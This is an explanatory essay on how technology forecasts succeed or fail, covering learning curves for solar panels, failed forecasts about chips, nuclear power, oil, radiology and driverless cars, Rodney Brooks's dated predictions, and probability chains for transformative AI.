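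Cheaper panels lead people to buy more, so a correlation between production and cost doesn't show which causes the other. There is separate evidence that production has some effect on cost. Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict* (2021) summarises a review by Michael Grubb and colleagues of 228 papers. Few studies have tried to separate the two effects, but those that did found a strong effect of production on cost, through learning and economies of scale. Studies that removed the influence of research funding and material prices found a smaller learning rate that was still clearly positive. However, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites research in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

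The distinction matters most to someone deciding whether to act. A government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper is relying on the mechanism. If panels get cheaper because of time or unrelated research instead, the subsidy buys expensive panels early and gains little. A person who argued in 2000 that subsidies would create a mass market, and that the market would make solar cheap, was making a genuine single-mechanism forecast and was right. But the archives of backtests contain no forecasts like that, so they can't show how often such arguments succeed.

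Forecasters who accept the mechanism still have to decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* shows this for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Analysts can assume that every manufacturer learns from all the others, or that each region or design learns mostly on its own. Even with the same learning rate, these assumptions lead to substantially different cost estimates.

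The next ten years could show whether solar panel prices depend on cumulative production or simply fall at a steady rate over time, because production may stop growing exponentially. If the world keeps adding 600 GW a year, cumulative capacity will rise from 2,800 GW at the end of 2025 to 8,800 GW at the end of 2035, or 1.65 doublings. With a 20% price drop per doubling, Wright's law predicts that panels will become about 31% cheaper over that period, while Moore's law predicts 63%.

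## When have single-mechanism forecasts failed?

Anyone who argued in 2000 that mass production would make solar panels cheap was right, but similar arguments about other technologies have been wrong. The table lists forecasts that are well known because they failed and leaves out similar ones that succeeded, so it shows how forecasts that rely on one driver go wrong but not how often.

| Technology | Driver | Prediction | Outcome |
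|---|---|---|---|
| Computer processors | Smaller transistors | 2002: chips running at 30 gigahertz by 2010 | Intel's chips were still below 4 gigahertz |
| Supersonic airliners | Faster engines | 1960s: a market for about 500 by 1990 | Airlines flew 14 |
| US nuclear power | Cheap fuel | 1972: 825 to 1,500 gigawatts by 2000 | 98 gigawatts |
| US oil | Depletion of a fixed stock | 1956: output peaks by about 1970, then declines for good | Output peaked in 1970 but passed that peak in 2018 |
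| Radiology | Machine learning | 2016: AI outperforms radiologists within five or ten years, so stop training them | The US has about 10% more radiologists |
| Self-driving cars | Machine learning | 2017: 18 predictions by executives, due by 2025 | None came true on time |

Single-mechanism forecasts have failed mainly because the driver they relied on stopped, because it continued but another input became scarce, or because the technology worked but people were slow to adopt it.

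### The driver stopped

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. Clock speeds rose for decades as transistors shrank. In 2002, Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, said the company was on track for 30 gigahertz (30 billion steps a second) by 2010. The industry's 2001 roadmap projected almost 29 gigahertz by 2016. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and today's fastest desktop chips reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts.

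Heat was the obstacle. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. Each generation of transistors was about 30% narrower, which cut the capacitance and the voltage by about 30% each and let the clock run about 40% faster. Each transistor therefore used about half as much power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the chip produced no more heat.

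This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off. At a constant voltage, the same shrinkage leaves the power per transistor unchanged (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1), so the heat per square centimetre doubles each generation.

Manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, but used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip instead of making one processor faster. The 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors, while Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion. Transistor counts and clock speeds had risen together for thirty years, so forecasters could not have told from the trends alone that only transistor counts would keep rising.

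Engineers knew about the problem. Luu recalls that university classes at the time taught that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Gelsinger warned in 2001 that, on current trends, chips would give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and the surface of the sun by 2015. A year later he still forecast chips running at 30 gigahertz, presumably because he expected engineers to solve this problem as they had solved earlier ones.

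Transport forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s also relied on a curve. They plotted the top speed of the fastest vehicles of each period, from trains to rockets, and extended the line. This was trend extrapolation with the added assumption that a new kind of engine would take over whenever an old one reached its limit. The method worked for a while. According to a story that futurists often tell, US Air Force analysts extended such a curve in 1953 and found that vehicles would reach orbital speed within about four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

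The Wright brothers flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 in 1969, so the top speed of human travel doubled roughly every seven years. If that had continued, people would now be travelling at about 8 million miles an hour, more than 1% of the speed of light, but nobody has gone much faster than Apollo 10. Chemical fuels limit how fast a rocket can carry a useful load, and the US government cancelled its nuclear rocket programme in 1973.

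Airliners stopped getting faster because the extra speed used too much fuel, made too much noise and saved too little time. The engineering worked, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Speed also has diminishing returns. On a 3,000-mile trip, going from 300 to 600 miles an hour saves five hours, but doubling the speed again saves only two and a half. Most airliners now cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958.

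### Another input became scarce

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Wellock, in *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase for the US nuclear regulator, stresses that Strauss was speaking for himself. Strauss had just said that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions, and a former commissioner later said nobody had taken the remark very seriously. In the full sentence, quoted in Atomic Insights' *Too Cheap to Meter*, Strauss also promised an end to famine and much longer lives.

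The commission's official forecasts are a better test because they gave numbers and dates. Even the lowest figure in its 1972 forecast for 2000 was more than eight times the actual capacity. The forecast had seemed reasonable because utilities had ordered an average of 23 reactors a year since 1965. The magazine Resources reported that nuclear plants made up more than half of the new steam-powered capacity that utilities planned in 1966, and that the commission kept raising its long-range projection. But some early prices were misleading because manufacturers had sold a number of plants at fixed prices and absorbed the extra cost when construction proved more expensive than they expected.

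Nuclear fuel did stay cheap, but it usually makes up less than a fifth of the cost of nuclear electricity. Most of the rest is the cost of building the plant, including interest on the loans. Construction costs rose as regulators added safety requirements, builders changed designs partway through, and interest rates climbed.

In the mid-1980s, the Wilson Quarterly described the American nuclear industry's recent history as one of high costs, court fights and cancellations. Reactors already supplied about half of the electricity in France and Belgium. The technology was much the same, so the American utilities' problem was building plants affordably and with enough public support.

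Slower growth in demand also contributed to the error. US electricity use roughly doubled between 1972 and 2000. If it had kept growing at its earlier rate of about 7% a year, it would have increased more than sixfold. If the commission assumed that the earlier growth would continue, slower demand would explain a factor of about three in its error, and rising costs and cancelled plants would have to explain the rest.

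Forecasters who rely on scarcity can make the opposite mistake. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, forecast US oil production from a single constraint, the amount of oil in the ground. Production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under the production curve can't exceed the total recoverable oil. If the curve is roughly symmetrical, production peaks when half the oil is gone. Hubbert estimated the total at 150 to 200 billion barrels, which put the peak between about 1965 and 1970. Production was growing so fast that another 50 billion barrels would delay the peak by only about five years.

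US oil production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and fell to about 5 million by 2008, which made Hubbert famous. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, to extract oil from shale that had been too expensive to exploit. The country now produces about 13.4 million barrels a day, and its total output has passed 200 billion barrels, Hubbert's highest estimate of what it would ever produce.

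Hubbert treated the recoverable total as fixed, but it depends on prices and technology. High prices gave companies a reason to develop shale, just as they gave solar manufacturers a reason to end the polysilicon shortage. His forecast for world oil production failed sooner. He expected a peak around 2000, but the world was then producing about twice as much as he had predicted, and production has risen since.

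Hubbert's record also depends on when someone checks it. In 2000, his US forecast looked like one of the best long-range forecasts ever made, because its date was right and production had fallen for most of the thirty years since. A forecaster can identify the right driver and predict a turning point correctly but still be wrong about what follows.

### The technology worked but adoption lagged

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Gans, who was there, remembers finding the argument compelling. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice also depended on what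 else radiologists do and on how hospitals work.

Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and that employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage raised demand, so these figures don't show that AI had no effect. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

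His prediction about reading scans has held up better. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) describes models that beat radiologists on standard tests, including a 2017 model that detects pneumonia. But a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital, and most of the models on sale in 2025 looked for a single condition in one type of image. Models have since improved, and *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that some can now write a preliminary interpretation of a scan.

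Better models don't remove all the obstacles to automated diagnosis. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Mousa found that standard malpractice policies now often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, partly because one faulty program could harm many patients.

Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. It took up 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals that Mousa cites. If AI did all of the reading and the other work grew in line with the number of scans, the same radiologists could handle 56% more scans (1 ÷ 0.64). Demand has grown by that much before, with American use of medical imaging rising by 60% per insured patient between 2000 and 2008 as hospitals switched from film to faster digital systems. But a reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists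 now work remotely and do little except read scans, so AI could replace more of their work.

Faster reading of scans can also shift the shortage to the technologists who take them, because software can't read a scan until someone has taken it. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of these technologists than expected for its size. Jones has an interest in the subject, since he runs workforce programmes for a large hospital system there.

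Companies made similar promises about self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford said it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and none had come true.

The executives relied mainly on rapid progress in machine learning, and the cars did learn to handle most driving. But a company can't remove the driver until the car can handle rare situations or get help from someone who can. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the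 workers fell behind, and cars blocked intersections.

Driverless taxis are now a real business, but they arrived several years later than forecast. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was serving 14 cities by September. It gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But its cars carried no passenger for 48% of the miles they drove in the state between July and September, which raises the cost of each ride.

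### Brooks's predictions from obstacles

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people often confuse them. He mostly predicts that something will happen no earlier than a given year, because of practical obstacles.

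| Brooks's 2018 prediction | His date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo serves 14 cities |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo has come close in San Francisco since 2024, with remote helpers |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
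| A laboratory robot carries a package from a van to inside a front door | Not before 2025 | No convincing demonstration |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | Between 2022 and 2026 | Both companies have paused flights |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, in 2023 |

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. Electric car enthusiasts called him a pessimist in 2018, but electric cars' share of US car sales is still less than a third of the level he thought possible by 2027.

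Brooks's record looks better than it is because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside the predictions about electric cars and the package-carrying robot would also have been right so far. Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. The executives faced a harder test because they named years by which things would happen.

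Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a technology arriving before Brooks's date. He acknowledges that the San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he predicted for 2032 or later, and that it came eight years early. An executive who had promised it for 2021 would have been off by only three years. Brooks doesn't count this as a clear miss, because people had expected cars that needed no human help. "Driverless" was commonly understood that way in 2018, but passengers may not care whether someone occasionally helps from an office.

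The cars also seem to need less help than he thought. In January 2026 he wrote that they were believed to need it every few miles. In the California data that Hubbard analysed, the cars stopped for remote assistance about once every 200 miles. This figure may leave out requests that workers answered while the car was moving, but the gap between the two estimates is large.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks relaxed his definition to allow remote helpers and declared his 50-city prediction correct before its deadline. He reasoned that Waymo would be in about ten cities by the end of 2026 and could not expand fivefold in a year. Waymo was in 14 by September, but it would still have to more than triple that number to reach 50, so he will probably be right.

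Brooks also says he did not foresee the very rapid growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. The total rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 at the start of 2026, or about 38% a year. He had made no prediction about Falcon 9, so this miss doesn't appear in his score. SpaceX was its own customer for about half of the launches, mostly to build its Starlink internet network, so it didn't have to wait for demand from other companies.

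His prediction about AI is harder to defend. He expected the next big thing to go beyond deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and the popular press to be writing by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. He counts large language models as a success because they became the next big thing in 2023 and the key research paper had appeared by 2017, as he had predicted. But large language models are deep learning systems, so the biggest advance in AI since 2018 came from the method whose limits he had emphasised.

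## When have lists of obstacles misled?

Brooks's predictions about driverless cars have mostly been correct, but other forecasters who reasoned from obstacles have been badly wrong. Eight weeks before the first powered flight, a famous astronomer judged it impossible with known materials. Since the 1970s, chip experts have repeatedly predicted that transistors would soon stop shrinking.

### Newcomb on powered flight

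Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American scientists of his time, argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that a flying machine able to carry even one person would need "some new metal or some new force". He repeated the argument in a magazine article that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903.

Newcomb's main argument was that larger flying machines are harder to keep in the air. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area. He expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, and expected it to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

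Newcomb reprinted the 1903 article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. It adds several practical difficulties, including that a pilot who slowed down would begin to fall, and so could not land without wrecking the machine. Newcomb also argued that an engine failure would kill everyone on board, whereas a ship with a broken engine still floats. He considered the impossibility of long flights with known materials, machinery and forces to be as fully proved as any physical fact could be.

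The law about size is correct, but it applies only to machines of the same shape. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could in effect combine many small machines. Newcomb accepted this, but asked how anyone would combine their forces. He had imagined a thin metal sheet 20 metres square and as stiff as a board. The Wrights used two fabric-covered wings with about an eighth of that area, stiffened with wooden struts and wires. Newcomb had considered steam and electric power, while the Wrights used a light petrol engine.

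Some of the obstacles Newcomb listed already had answers when he wrote in 1903. The Wrights had landed safely from hundreds of glides in 1902, without an engine. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown unmanned steam-powered models for more than half a mile in 1896. Langley then declared that he had shown mechanical flight to be practicable, in the same magazine that later published Newcomb's article (reprinted in Library of America, 2013). But Langley's full-sized machine crashed two weeks before Newcomb's article appeared, so pessimism looked reasonable. After a pilot flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* noted that the aircraft, made of metal, wood and canvas, had required no new force or material.

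### The predicted end of transistor scaling

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finer the image, the smaller the transistors. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts had been confidently predicting the end of this method since 1977. They used a standard formula from optics:

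smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the lens and the chemical coating. In the late 1970s experts put k at 1, the shortest practical wavelength at 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and the largest usable aperture at 0.167. These values give a limit of 1.44 microns, and the experts expected X-rays or beams of electrons to replace light before 1990.

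The formula was right, but the limit on the aperture came partly from what chipmakers wanted. A larger lens gives a finer image but keeps it in focus over a smaller depth. Chipmakers wanted a depth three times the size of the smallest feature, but later learned to work with less. Lens makers reached an aperture of 0.43, and better coatings and techniques brought k below 0.5 in laboratories. With an aperture of 0.43 and a k of 0.5, the same light can print features of 0.28 microns, a fifth of the supposed limit.

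By 1994, according to Henderson, experts had replaced the old limit with one of about 0.2 microns and expected optical lithography to stop being the leading method within three or four years. Hardin's *Lasers in lithography* reports that Motorola was already producing 0.18-micron features, and that features smaller than 0.15 microns would require lenses that didn't absorb deep ultraviolet light.

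Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, explains how chipmakers later printed even smaller features. Even with the best lenses, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (0.193 microns) should not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used it for chip generations named "45 nanometre" down to "14 nanometre", though by then these names no longer matched the size of any one feature. Engineers computed distorted masks whose blurred images had the right shape.

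Forecasts about Moore's law followed a similar pattern. *Why Quantum Information Processing* (2003) extended the trend to the point where a transistor would contain about one impurity atom, and concluded that the law would make no sense beyond about 2020. In 2012, Scientific American's *Moore's Law* reported that even optimists, including Gordon Moore, thought the law might run into trouble in about a decade. Progress has slowed, but manufacturers were still putting more transistors on chips in 2024.

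### Why solutions are harder to foresee than obstacles

Newcomb and the chip experts could see what was wrong with existing machines by studying them, but the solutions either did not exist yet or came from work they weren't following. Henderson argues that years of small improvements had led engineers to mistake the current performance of lenses and coatings for fixed limits. Identifying an obstacle also gives people a reason to remove it. Energy modelers overlooked this when they capped the growth of solar power in their models.

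But forecasters can miss obstacles too. The executives who promised driverless cars by 2021 underestimated how long it would take to handle rare situations. People also remember Newcomb because he was wrong, and forget most of the doubters who were right. Newcomb himself described a case in which Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky, and enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the idea absurd.

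### Multiplying ten probabilities

A forecaster who multiplies the chances of many steps can get a very low number even if no single estimate looks extreme. Ten steps give 35% if each has a 90% chance, 11% at 80%, and 3% at 70%. Someone who estimates 70% for every step when the right figure is 80% ends up with about a quarter of the correct probability.

Chris Mack, a specialist in printing circuits, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that only 10 to 20% of transistors worked in the early 1960s. The share of eight-transistor chips that worked was similar, because one flaw often ruined several neighbouring transistors, which concentrated the failures on the same chips. If each transistor's chance of working had been an independent 20%, only about one chip in 400,000 would have worked.

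Steps in a forecast can share causes in the same way. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success if the technology is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. The forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely, so each step on its own has a 70% chance. Multiplying the ten 70% chances together gives 3%. The right answer is the average of 0.95¹⁰ and 0.45¹⁰, which is 30%.

Multiplying 70% for every step underestimates the chance that all the steps succeed, because each success makes the next more likely. If the first step succeeds, the technology is more likely to be the easy kind, so the chance of the second step rises from 70% to 79%. After five successes, the chance of the sixth is 94%.

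Alternative routes also raise the estimated chance of success. Suppose a technology requires ten steps, and the planned method for each has a 70% chance of working. If a substitute works half the time when the planned method fails, each step has an 85% chance of success, and the chance that all ten succeed is 20%.

Forecasts made by multiplying the probabilities of individual steps can also be too high, because the forecaster may leave out steps. Omitting two steps with a 70% chance each would make the forecast about twice as high as it should be.

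### A 0.4% chance of transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. They defined "transformative" AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both expected spectacular progress in AI before 2043.

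| Step, given the earlier ones | Their estimate | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | Much progress, still open |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Largely true for computer work, open for physical work |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | True for many computer tasks, open for the rest |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Open |
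| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | Growing fast, but the amount needed is unknown |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | No derailment so far |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | No derailment so far |
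| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

The second step has held up poorly for work done at a computer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that people need 20 to 30 years of sequential experience to learn complex jobs, and that AI trained the same way would not be ready by 2043. Developers have instead trained models on stored text and on huge numbers of parallel attempts. AI agents now finish many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a full day, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

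The lowest estimate, 16%, depends heavily on biology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, mainly because a real neuron is far more complex than an artificial one. On 2023 hardware, that much computing would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They allowed that AI might need far more or far less computing power than a brain, but gave only a 20% chance that it would need less than about a thousandth as much.

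In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) uses a figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain. At Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 prices, that much computing would cost $2.50 an hour. So the hardest step in their chain may have been nearly impossible in 2023 or already within reach, depending on one disputed figure for the brain's computing speed. Today's models cost nowhere near $250,000 an hour to run, which suggests that much valuable work needs far less computing than their estimate for the brain, though it doesn't show that nearly all work does.

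Their evidence about algorithms came partly from four tasks that AI had failed to master: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm. The driving example looks weaker now that Waymo runs driverless taxis in many cities. In 2023 they wrote that driverless cars had made no difference to taxi jobs, though they also said that commercial success this decade would not surprise them. Their doubts about radiology have held up better.

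The lack of wars or other derailments so far is weak evidence against the estimates in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely". The paper's last five estimates multiply to a 38% chance of avoiding every derailment until 2043. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, the chance of reaching December 2026 without one would be 84%.

Changing the inputs shows which estimates matter most.

| Change to their estimates | Chance by 2043 |
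|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| No derailments at all | 1.1% |
| Cost step raised from 16% to 80% | 2% |
| Cost and learning steps both at 80% | 4% |
| First three steps at 90% each | 8% |
| First three at 90%, robots and chips at 80% | 18% |
| All ten at 90% | 35% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that readers who tried their own numbers would struggle to get above 10%. Raising the first three estimates to 100% and leaving the last seven unchanged gives only 10.4%. Anyone who agrees with the contest's judges therefore has to reject some of the estimates for robots, chips and derailments as well, or the structure of the chain.

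### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many critics rejected the structure. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the general error the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them into a tiny one. He explained the error partly by forecasters failing to update and neglecting other routes to the event. He also thought people are reluctant to write down probabilities near 100%, even for stages that deserve them.

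The standard example is a political forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, such as surviving closer scrutiny and doing well in the first states to vote. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. If his supporters were unusually loyal, that loyalty helped him at every stage, so each success should have raised the estimates for the remaining stages. Silver later said that his early odds were educated guesses, not the output of a statistical model.

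One surprise doesn't prove that a 2% estimate was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. There also seems to be no scored archive of forecasts made by multiplying probabilities that would show whether they are usually too low. The case against such forecasts rests on the arithmetic and a few memorable failures.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection, acknowledging that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they said their estimates were conditional and that they had described the steps broadly enough to cover many routes. For example, they assumed a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does. They also thought AGI would raise the risk of regulation and war, because it would frighten governments and threaten rival countries.

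This answers the charge that they forgot to make their estimates conditional, but the conditional estimates may still be wrong. If companies have massively expanded chip production, as the fifth step requires, more of it will probably be outside Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion would do less damage. Better algorithms would also make AI cheaper to run, quicker to learn and better at controlling robots, so success at the first step should raise the estimates for the next three considerably.

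The list was also lopsided because it included five kinds of event that could derail progress but omitted any that could speed it up, such as an international race or an expensive early AGI that helps design cheaper ones. Adding three independent events of this kind, each with a 5% chance of happening and bringing about transformative AGI by 2043, would raise the estimate from 0.4% to 14.5%. At 1% each, they would raise it to 3.3%.

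The best defence of such chains is that they make explicit the assumptions that a single story leaves unstated. A reader can find the 16%, trace it to a claim about neurons and replace it. Someone who says only that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2043 gives critics no individual estimates to examine. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also hoped that their framework would help people with very different views find where they disagreed, and it can do that even if the final 0.4% is far too low.

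### Judging future AI by what it finds easy today

Forecasters often treat whatever AI can't yet do as an obstacle, and assume it will next master tasks like those it already does. Erdil argues that this approach has failed repeatedly. In 2013 the economists Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could only do tasks whose rules a programmer could specify. Deep learning soon removed that requirement, because models learn from data. Other economists then described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, shortly before models began to write text and draw pictures. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could do, which did not include answering questions, programming or mathematics.

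Erdil finds the same error in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which also multiplies several factors. It assumes that language models could automate about 20% of US work, measured by wages, and that this would be worth the cost in about 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of work. Savings of about 15% on those tasks add roughly 0.8% to productivity, close to Acemoglu's figure of 0.7% for the gain in output over ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better versions of existing models, but not for AI that learns to do new kinds of work. If AI could automate 60% of work and 60% of that were worth automating, the same calculation would give a productivity gain of about 6%.

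Erdil suggests starting instead with how hard each task is in principle, using the brain as proof that a certain amount of computing and data is enough. Developers already have roughly that much of both for most tasks, so they still need an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that finding one could take anywhere from the amount of computing already spent on AI to 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit based on evolution, and that each tenfold increase within that range is equally likely to be enough. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would then give about a 20% chance of success, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model.

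This method has no comparable record of success, and its result depends heavily on assuming that every tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough. Erdil accepts that extending trends is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does passably. Forecasts based on what AI should be able to do can also go wrong when they ignore the rest of the job, as Hinton's advice about radiologists did. Erdil's criticism is strongest against forecasters who treat AI's current weaknesses as permanent.

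### When a list of obstacles is sound

An obstacle should lower a forecast sharply only if it blocks a step that is required and has no substitute. The square-cube law did not stop the Wrights, because they could change the shape of the machine. Heat stopped the rise in clock speeds because engineers found no affordable way around it. Markov notes that the chip industry had expected 10 gigahertz from a generation of processors that reached only 3 to 4.

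A real obstacle may also block only one of several routes to a goal. In 2015, Mack warned in IEEE Spectrum that transistors might soon stop getting cheaper, because finer printing was raising the cost of each square centimetre of silicon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found signs that this had happened. One of Nvidia's AI computers offered about 1.9 million transistors per dollar in 2020, and its successor offered 1.8 million in 2023, although these prices include Nvidia's profit. Yet the newer chips did about twice as much AI computing per dollar, because engineers had designed them better for that work.

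Obstacles are stronger evidence against a particular design than against a goal. In 2013 Allyn-Feuer argued that the Hyperloop, a plan to send passenger capsules through near-vacuum tubes on cushions of air, would not work as proposed. By his account, every company that tried it abandoned the main features of the design. His argument would not have justified predicting that nobody would ever build faster trains.

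A short deadline makes an obstacle more serious, because substitutes take time to develop. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list six major improvements to transistors that took 12 to 40 years to go from early work to mass production. This is good support for their estimate of a less than 1% chance that a new technology will replace silicon transistors on a large scale in time for AGI by 2043, but AI may not need a replacement for silicon transistors.

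Forecasters can also reduce the error from shared causes by estimating the cause first. In the example of the technology that is either easy or hard, a forecaster who first asks which kind it is and then multiplies the steps separately for each case gets 30% instead of 3%.

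## What have AI forecasting tournaments found?

Since 2022, several groups have asked large numbers of people for numerical forecasts of AI progress and compared the forecasts with what happened. The forecasters mostly underestimated what AI could do by the dates in question. The results don't clearly favour single-mechanism or multi-factor reasoning, because simple trend lines often did as well as the forecasters.

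### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people answer questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned to the AI results that later occurred. The first three rows cover benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

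| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The four results are weaker evidence than four independent misses, because better language models improve performance on all four.

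Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both fields, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about these two climate technologies. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. General caution about new technology could produce this pattern without any special insight into which technologies would succeed.

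Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Skill still mattered, because educated members of the public did far worse than the typical participant.

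The questions suited the simple rules because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules' overall success therefore doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold medal.

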